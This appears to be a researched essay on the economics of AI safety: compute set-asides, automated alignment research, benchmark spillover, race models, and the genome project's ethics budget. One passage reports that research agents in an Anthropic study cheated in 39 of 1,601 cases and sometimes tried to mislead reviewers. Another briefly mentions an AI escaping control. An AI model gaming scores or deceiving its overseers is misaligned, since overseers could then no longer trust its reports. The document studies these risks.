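In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing, provided the company keeps buying chips and then resumes research at full strength. With more compute, the company passes through the later stages faster and spends less time with each dangerous AI model. The AI Futures Project fears this kind of rush after an international agreement ends, when unused chips could make AI advance very quickly. The result holds only if rushing doesn't make each step more dangerous, but in practice, faster progress would leave staff less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

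### Rivals and mislabelled research

Both papers assume that one company follows the rules. They represent a rival only as a fixed 12-month limit on delay, so it cannot speed up, slow down or copy the leader in response. The calculations therefore describe what a well-enforced rule might achieve, but not whether a company would accept it while competitors kept going.

They also assume that a regulator can tell the three uses of compute apart. Serving customers is fairly easy to recognise, although the AI Futures Project warns that a company could sell its model to an outside firm that generates training data with it, then buy the data back. The group would ban companies from buying such data or training on what their customers do.

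Safety research is much harder to check. If a third of the compute covered by the 14.8 percent rule went to capability research labeled as safety, safety knowledge would grow 20 percent faster than usual instead of 36 percent, and customers would lose just as much service. With a 25 percent minimum, a company could relabel work it already planned and appear to give up much more than it did.

Publishing the results would discourage this. But if companies also had to publish all the code, they might protect their secrets by keeping their most advanced models and methods out of safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant to those models. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies withhold some details with an auditor's approval. It also suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capability research,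 and raising it towards 25 percent only if the published work improved safety.

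## What the diverted resources buy

Moving chips, money or staff into safety work is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger, and nobody yet knows how much it does. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a researcher who makes a model more honest cannot tell whether the chance of disaster has fallen by a tenth or not at all.

Researchers instead measure behaviour they can provoke in a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as questions that tempt a model to state something it knows is false. Benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring rare failures. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, testers need to run about three million tasks without a failure, and the tasks have to resemble real use. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 internal AI agents finished ten tasks a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur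 about twice a week.

### Automated safety researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic that measured what a given amount of compute achieves on such tests. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick.

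Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions, and the rules forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model. The score on each benchmark was

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

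so a model that improved from 60 to 80 out of 100 closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. The evaluator rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The agents' best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never worked on, and still worked in models up to 4.7 times larger.

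The agents could test an idea and try again, while the humans submitted theirs once. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better, and that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The paper's first version was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but they later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to well-characterised failures.

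Gan's model makes it easy to see that closing a benchmark gap is different from reducing risk. In the model, a month of safety research at the usual pace lowers all later danger by 8.3 percent. If closing 85 percent of a benchmark gap lowered the danger by 85 percent, one two-day run would be worth 22 months of research, which nobody claims.

In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the score probably overstates how well its training data worked.

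### If chips can replace staff

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 paid to one researcher for eight hours. The agents' total excludes about 75 hours of chip time for training the small models and the salaries of the people who chose and checked the benchmarks.

If this works more widely, a shortage of researchers will be a weaker reason for a company to spend little on safety. The company could use chips to do safety work directly, though it would have to give up more of them for other uses. How it divided its compute would then be a better indicator of its priorities than its headcount is.

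Automation also speeds up capability research, possibly more than it speeds up safety research. A capability researcher can often see within hours whether a model writes better code, while some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked independently for days. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

Someone also has to check the work. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research depends on judgments that are hard to supervise. Even without trying to deceive anyone, automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and a company might then release a dangerous model believing it was safe.

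Chen and colleagues caught an agent cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight of the 39, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported in the study came from these cases, but the count would not include an agent that hid its cheating better.

### Safety work that improves the product

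Safety research can also make a technology more powerful, an effect known as spillover. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then rewards the first model for giving such answers. Researchers concerned about alignment helped develop the method to teach AI what people want.

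Training models with human feedback turned out to be very good for business. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of an OpenAI model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that the training made small models worse at standard language tests but large ones better. It also improved the programming of models already specialised in code.

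Bai and colleagues collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two goals conflicted. A model trained only on which answers people found helpful did much worse than chance at picking the harmless ones. The commercial benefit probably came mainly from the helpfulness data, so the harmlessness work was closer to a real diversion of resources.

People dispute whether the method sped up AI as a whole. Paul Christiano, one of its developers, defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that others would have developed it anyway and that safety researchers account for a small part of progress in capability. A critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT, which owed much of its success to the method, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. A respondent estimated that this was 2 to 5 percent of all AI investment and guessed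 that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether simpler training on examples of good conversation would have produced an equally successful product. The evidence is thin, and the critic relied mainly on an early Microsoft chatbot that behaved badly and may have been trained without human feedback. But even four weeks is shorter than Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model. If the guess is roughly right, the spillover was a modest downside of a method that nearly every developer went on to use.

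### Measuring spillover

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose that researchers report how much a method improves both safety and general ability, and prefer methods that shift the balance towards safety. Suppose one method adds 10 points to a safety score and nothing to capability, while another adds 12 points to each. They would favour the first, because greater capability can make a model either safer or more dangerous. Points on two different tests are not directly comparable, so the balance works better as a warning sign than as an exact ratio. The capability checks in Anthropic's experiment guard only against a loss of ability, so they would not disqualify a method that made a model more powerful.

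A second problem is that a safety benchmark may largely measure general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on a dozen standard tests, then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. A correlation of 1 means that the safety benchmark ranks the models exactly as general capability does, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every benchmark in the table.

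| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
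| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first four benchmarks are hard to tell apart from them. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had high correlations with capability, according to *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post that accompanied the paper. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety. The last three benchmarks are more useful for deciding where to divert resources, because more capable models tended to do worse on them.

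Newer studies support the distinction between knowing what is right and doing it. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would choose to use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower.

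But the benchmarks themselves are unreliable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one version of BBQ, often the only bias test companies report when they release a model, correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with scores on other bias tests.

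Patterns can also appear by chance in small samples. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first found a correlation of 0.85 between general knowledge and the ability to recognise harmless behaviour. It fell to 0.16 when they increased the sample from nine models to 20. On another measure from the same benchmark, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of 21 real models. *Safetywashing* also used a small sample, of 26 models, so only the large differences it reports deserve much weight.

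Correlations across models also don't measure whether a particular method works. They show what tends to happen as companies build stronger models, while a safety researcher wants to know what the method changes when the model stays the same size.

### Why spillover can help safety

Many safety researchers would reply that spillover is the reason their methods get used. Bai and colleagues expected training with human feedback to make models easier to use and sell, so developers would have little reason to release models without it. Developers may never use a method outside the laboratory if it makes a model safer but slower and less helpful. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept part of this argument, since they want researchers to make safety features cheaper so that future developers will include more of them.

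The reply is a convincing defence of doing such work, but a less convincing reason to divert resources to it, because companies will often fund it anyway. Public money, donations and compute set aside for safety will usually achieve more on problems that customers would not pay to solve, such as detecting models that behave well only when tested.

### Protecting the world outside the laboratory

Diverted resources can also pay for defensive capacity. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a rough formula from risk analysis:

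risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

Alignment research mainly reduces the hazard, by making the AI itself less dangerous. Vaccines and secured software reduce vulnerability, while hospitals and spare power stations help a society cope.

Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 for "differential technological development", which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. A society is safer if the ability to make a vaccine within weeks arrives before the ability to easily design a new virus. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed this idea into a principle for research funders and governments. They recommend speeding up technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it or replace it, and delaying the dangerous ones where necessary.

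Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put more weight on the first half of this advice in a 2023 essay. His "defensive acceleration" would speed up work on protection against disease, cyberattacks and disinformation, and on sturdier physical infrastructure. He prefers defences that people can use without handing more power to a government or a large company. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to agree to slow down, but faster defence helps little if the threat speeds up even more.

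Defences can also be useful if the feared danger never comes. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, looks for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research. These include technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption. Better-secured hospital computers, for example, would also stop ordinary criminals.

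### Early access for defenders

Anthropic tried this approach with Mythos, the model it considered too dangerous to release in April 2026. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave the model to large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The recipients were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

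At the launch, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Most were still unpatched, so the published count measured only what the model could find, and the benefit depended on how quickly people could repair the software.

The credits may have cost Anthropic much less than $100 million. At its average ratio of revenue to serving cost, providing them would cost about $15 million. Anthropic gave up more than that if the chips could have served other customers. But it also gained goodwill from companies that buy its models or supply its chips.

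A simple model explains why a head start is valuable. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that better tools for finding software flaws may help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. Attackers can use the flaws that they have found and defenders have missed, which number on average

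100 × p × (1 − p)

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If each side finds 10 percent, attackers have nine flaws they can use, because defenders have also found the tenth. The number attackers can use rises to 25 when each side finds 50 percent, then falls to nine at 90 percent and one at 99 percent. It is also one if defenders get the better tool first and find 90 percent while attackers still find 10 percent.

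Defence scales well in software because the number of flaws is limited and one repair can protect every user, but it scales badly when people cannot install the repair, as with old medical devices, or when programmers add flaws faster than they remove them. Defending against pathogens is even harder, because an attacker needs only one that works, while defenders may have to vaccinate billions of people against it. Clean indoor air and good masks are more promising because they work against many pathogens, including new ones.

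External defences help least against an AI system that has escaped human control. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people might then have no ability to cope. A society that had secured its computers and laboratories in advance could still hinder such a system, but the AI might find ways around the defences that no human attacker would.

### How quickly money can be spent well

With more money, factories can make more masks and air filters, but safety research is harder to expand. Only a small share of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package of catastrophe defences goes to AI.

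The shortage of trained people is the most obvious limit on what extra money can buy. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment work at Anthropic has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. A donor who doubles the money available this year cannot double the number of people with several years of experience, and some of the extra money will raise their pay. Automated researchers may ease the shortage, but so far mainly on problems where a benchmark can show whether a method works.

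Money alone also cannot buy access to the models that matter most. The agents in Anthropic's main experiment worked on small open models that anyone can download, but only Anthropic could let them work on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. Even a university with a large grant would have needed Anthropic's permission. Governments can negotiate access for their own testers, as Britain has done, and companies can admit outside evaluators, but each arrangement takes time and requires the company's consent.

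Good ideas may also run short. In Anthropic's experiment, 98 percent of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique, and 95 percent of those for reducing power seeking used another. The variety of ideas did not grow as the agents kept working, and more training data did not improve the scores. Requiring more novelty produced a method that did much better on power seeking in the simulated audit, but one that did worse on flattery. Agents have nothing to optimise when nobody knows how to test for a danger, so the first thing worth funding in those cases is a good test, and designing one still takes people who understand the danger.

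## How competition raises the cost of caution

A company that moves chips and staff to safety work bears the whole cost, but the benefit to the world depends partly on its competitors. If a less careful company overtakes it, that work may protect only a product that few people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies that delay releases for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious rivals, and that countries may face the same choice. Economists who have modeled this problem disagree about how easily companies can escape it.

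### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, the winner depends mostly on capability, so a team gains little by dropping precautions.

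Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the two effects balance:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. No team can then gain by changing its choice alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

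| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams nearly always does. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when the importance of skill (μ) is 4 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the best of five teams is more likely to be strong enough to compete while taking precautions.

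Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

The same set-up shows what a team loses by being careful alone. Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, and μ and e are both 1. Each team then chooses a safety level of s = 0.5. If one team switches to complete safety and the other doesn't react, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. The risk of disaster falls only from 50 percent to 44 percent, although it would fall to zero if both teams switched.

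But if the rival learns of the switch in time to respond, its best choice is s = 0.82, because it can usually win without skimping as much on safety. The risk falls to 12 percent, and the careful team wins a third of the time, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 instead of falling to 0.125. In this model, a team loses by being cautious alone mainly when rivals can't see its caution or don't believe it will last.

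### What cheaper chips do

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, replace random capability with compute that companies have to buy. Each company divides its compute between performance and safety, and better performance can make safety harder to achieve. For two identical companies, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β

where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder performance makes safety. Suppose α and β are both ½, and cheap chips lead a company to use four times as much compute for each purpose. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 41 percent. If θ is 1.5, they worsen by 29 percent. Jensen and his co-authors found far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does, so nobody can say with confidence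 which case is closer to the truth.

A government could instead give cheap compute to one favoured company. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can win while being careful. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Backing the more safety-conscious company typically helps if it is much more concerned about safety than its rivals, but often reduces safety if it is only somewhat more concerned. This is a problem for plans to support the "responsible" developer, because the leading companies profess similar concerns.

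### Rivals that respond

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that spreading the same resources over more companies shifts them from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

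Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner in their model. If the industry is below the critical size, it also lowers the risk, because companies put enough of the extra resources into safety. Above that size, it raises the risk. Restricting chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few companies. Jensen and his co-authors argue that the effect of chip prices depends on the technology, whereas in this model the effect of resources depends on the number of competitors. Both could be right, so the effect of a chip tax is hard to predict.

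Companies in these models choose once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger outweighs the extra profit from advancing alone. A company can safely stop there because its rival will notice and stop too. If companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep advancing until a disaster happens.

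Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can also do harm when companies distrust each other. In one of the paper's examples, each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, the two can still stop together when detecting a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average. When it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither does. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about seven months.

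In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), their second paper, the same economists let companies slow down, pause and restart. AI is dangerous whenever it is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily, and a pause doesn't end the danger until safety catches up. Starting level with the threshold, both companies earn more by pacing than by racing forever if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the constant yearly rate of danger from racing, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development speed, and α − β is the yearly growth in profits when both race. (These letters mean different things in the chip model.) If safety progresses at half the fastest possible development speed and profits grow by 20 percent a year when both race, pacing is the better choice once the danger exceeds 10 percent a year.

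At intermediate levels of danger, companies may race even when pacing would be more profitable, simply because each expects the other to race. The only stable outcome is racing at low levels of danger and pacing at high levels. This makes the most extreme dangers somewhat less worrying, but a company protecting its own profits could still tolerate a yearly risk that most of the public would find appalling.

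*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about extreme danger. In its model, the prospect of coming second makes waiting so unattractive that players race however large the catastrophe would be. The disagreement depends largely on whether one company's restraint changes what its rival does next. That difference also explains why Fudenberg and Koh want companies to reveal their unreleased capabilities, while Armstrong and his co-authors find ignorance safest. Information helps a team in a one-off race decide when to cut corners, but in a continuing race it also lets companies reward restraint.

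People seem to copy each other's risk-taking. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the previous round. The players faced no real catastrophe, so the result is better evidence of imitation than of how much danger a company would accept.

### How strong the pull of winning would have to be

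Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competition to his model of compute. Three companies racing at full speed again take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If a rule required all three to devote the same share of compute to capability research, and that share was set to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent.

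Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept the delay. If impatience were the only consideration, a company would require a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard. Each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. To explain why a company would put half of its compute into capability research, the required reduction would have to be 8.3 points, and the desire to win must account for the difference.

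But Gan chose the strength of that desire to produce the 18-month race, so the calculation shows only how much companies would have to care about winning for such a race to occur. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no strength of desire produces a race at that speed.

His common rule is also extreme. Under the paper's formula, a 69-month schedule means putting about 0.06 percent of compute into capability research. Compute would grow almost 2,900-fold over that time, so the research would continue, but customers would wait more than four extra years for the final model. The rule leaves out that loss because Gan counts only the companies' gains and losses.

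If only one company adopts the slow share, its rivals slow down only partly. The world gets some of the benefit, but much less than under a common rule.

### What companies and governments have done

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange because it suggests that each company would pause if the others did.

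The next month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if its rivals continued. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows. The change also fits Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development alone. Yet Anthropic held back models in 2026 while rivals kept working, so competition limited its caution without eliminating it.

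Amodei argued for common restraint in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, and Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported the essay. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urges the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require.

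As Fudenberg and Koh note, critics such as Cory Doctorow replied that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows everyone also slows newcomers. But as Bueno de Mesquita argues in the UChicago Harris article, a company may also want a common rule because it would like to be more careful and can't do so alone without losing ground to competitors. The steps companies take on their own help distinguish the two motives. For example, a company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy but need not slow down.

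The voluntary White House accord has no penalties, reserves no compute for safety, and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as before, but that its audits could reduce the danger by improving safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that earlier voluntary measures remain effective over time.

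On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the following day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. These steps could make a later agreement easier, but they don't require either country to slow its AI development.

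### Four ways to share the cost

A rule that applies to every company makes caution easier because no company falls behind by obeying it. The four main proposals differ in who bears the burden and in how easily someone could cheat.

| Remedy | Who pays | What inspectors must observe | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of compute for safety | Customers, or the companies' capability research | What each company uses its chips for | Label capability research as safety |
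| Tax on chips | Companies that buy chips, and then their customers | Chip sales and rentals | Rent chips abroad, or get more out of each chip |
| Outside auditors | The audited company | Unreleased models and internal records | Pick a lenient auditor, or keep a project out of the audit |
| Verified agreement between countries | Both countries, in lost speed and perhaps military strength | Large data centres and the work done in them | Hide data centres, or stockpile chips and then withdraw |

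Requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety spreads the burden fairly evenly but leaves them free to race with the rest. In Gan's model, requiring all three companies to devote 25 percent lowers the risk from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. A ceiling on capability research could lower the risk much further, and inspectors would need much the same access to enforce it as to enforce a minimum share.

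A chip tax is the easiest of the four to collect, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, but its effect on safety is the least certain, because it also makes safety research more expensive. A refund for safety research would solve that problem, but inspectors would again have to decide which research counts. The tax would also hurt companies with little cash the most, so it might strengthen the largest developers. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer competitors makes the race safer, but the public would depend more on those that remained.

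Audits can lead a company to spend more on safety even without slowing it down. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to other businesses, which pay more for safer AI because failures cost them money. Audits and fines raise safety spending without using public money, but they reduce the profits from using AI and may delay its adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, at taxpayers' expense. Audits would also help companies keep an agreement to slow down, because a company that secretly broke it would have less time to build a lead before its rivals found out.

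An agreement between countries can cover foreign rivals that a national rule can't. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. There is no world government to punish a country that cheated, so the others would need a credible way to respond. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to deter cheating by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat might work, but a false alarm could start a conflict.

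### The less careful rival

The strongest case against slowing down is that someone worse may take the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this position, which holds that a country, usually the United States, should avoid restraining its own AI development and try to slow its competitors. American policy has moved in that direction. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's safety reporting requirements and that his administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson argue that the contest with China is not really a race and isn't worth running.

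A simple calculation shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose a careful country is ahead and its AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. A delay would cut that to 15 percent, but its rival's AI would carry a 40 percent risk. If q is the chance that the delay hands the rival the lead, the delay lowers the total risk only if

15(1 − q) + 40q < 20, so q < 0.2

The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest gain in safety can be worth less than keeping a careless rival behind. Someone who fears living under the rival's power even if its AI works will accept a still lower q. The delay is easier to justify if the rival would be about as careful or would also slow down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may release AI too early in order to be first, but may also wait too long in order to learn from others' mistakes.

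The value of q depends heavily on the size of the lead. The leading American companies are at most a few months apart, so none of them can delay for long without risking its position. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, but this is one group's judgment, and stolen models or published research would shorten the time. If the estimate is roughly right, American companies acting together have much more time for caution than any of them has alone.

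By Gan's formula, they could cut capability research from 50 percent of compute to about 8 percent before losing a twelve-month lead. His 69-month schedule would delay them by 51 months, more than four times that lead, so it would be realistic only if China slowed down too.

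## Research budgets reserved for risk and voluntary halts to research

Caution is expensive for AI companies because they have billions of dollars in revenue to lose and rivals only a few months behind. Scientists and their funders have sometimes taken precautions much earlier, before there were many products to sell. Some created a set-aside, a fixed share of a research budget reserved for studying risks or social effects. Others agreed to stop certain experiments.

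### The genome project's 5 percent

In October 1988 James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, became head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At the press conference he announced that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's social effects, an announcement that *Adapt or perish?* calls sudden and unexpected. The project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, raised fears that employers and insurers would use genetic tests to turn away anyone likely to fall ill.

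NIH first reserved 3 percent of its genome budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications and raised the share to 5 percent in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the Human Genome Project, reserved 3 percent after Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that a set-aside would show whether the department was serious. In 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum for NIH's genome centre. By the end of 1999 the two agencies had spent more than $76 million, mostly on university research into privacy, discrimination, consent and the use of genetic tests in medicine.

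The set-aside delayed the project only slightly. If the speed of sequencing had depended only on money, spending the whole budget on science would have finished the 13-year project at most eight months sooner. The real delay was probably shorter, because sequencing became much cheaper towards the end.

Watson also said the programme "kept us from being attacked", according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's working group, reported a harsher remark, that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had resigned in protest by then, so she was not a neutral witness, but both remarks suggest that the money was spent partly to avoid political attacks.

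Andrews resigned in 1996, after Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned book on genetics and behaviour. She accused the genome centre of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins replied that the group needed some limits because it was not an independent commission. By 1997 the working group no longer existed. Funding continued, but the committees that followed the group mainly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

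Dolan and colleagues credit the programme with contributing to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination, better consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data. Two of the three work at a centre that the programme funds, and laws have many causes. The consent and data rules did change how geneticists treat the people they study, but there is less evidence that the programme changed which research they did. According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher complained that the programme did too little to steer the science and could not be truly independent because it was inside the project.

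A fixed share guarantees that the money grows with the main budget, and nobody has to argue for it again every year. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2026) planned to renew the grants with only minor changes, almost four decades after Watson's announcement. Steady funding also pays for training, which received about $4 million of the programme's $22 million in 2020.

But a legal minimum can become a maximum. The institute's budget for outside research grew from $391 million to $437 million between 2018 and 2021, and the programme's share never rose above 5.4 percent. Funders elsewhere seem to have copied the number. The Dutch government reserved 4 percent of its genomics money in 2001, Norwegian programmes reserved 2 to 5 percent, and the geoengineering paper proposes 5 percent for research on altering the climate. None of these shares appears to be based on an estimate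 of how much research the dangers required.

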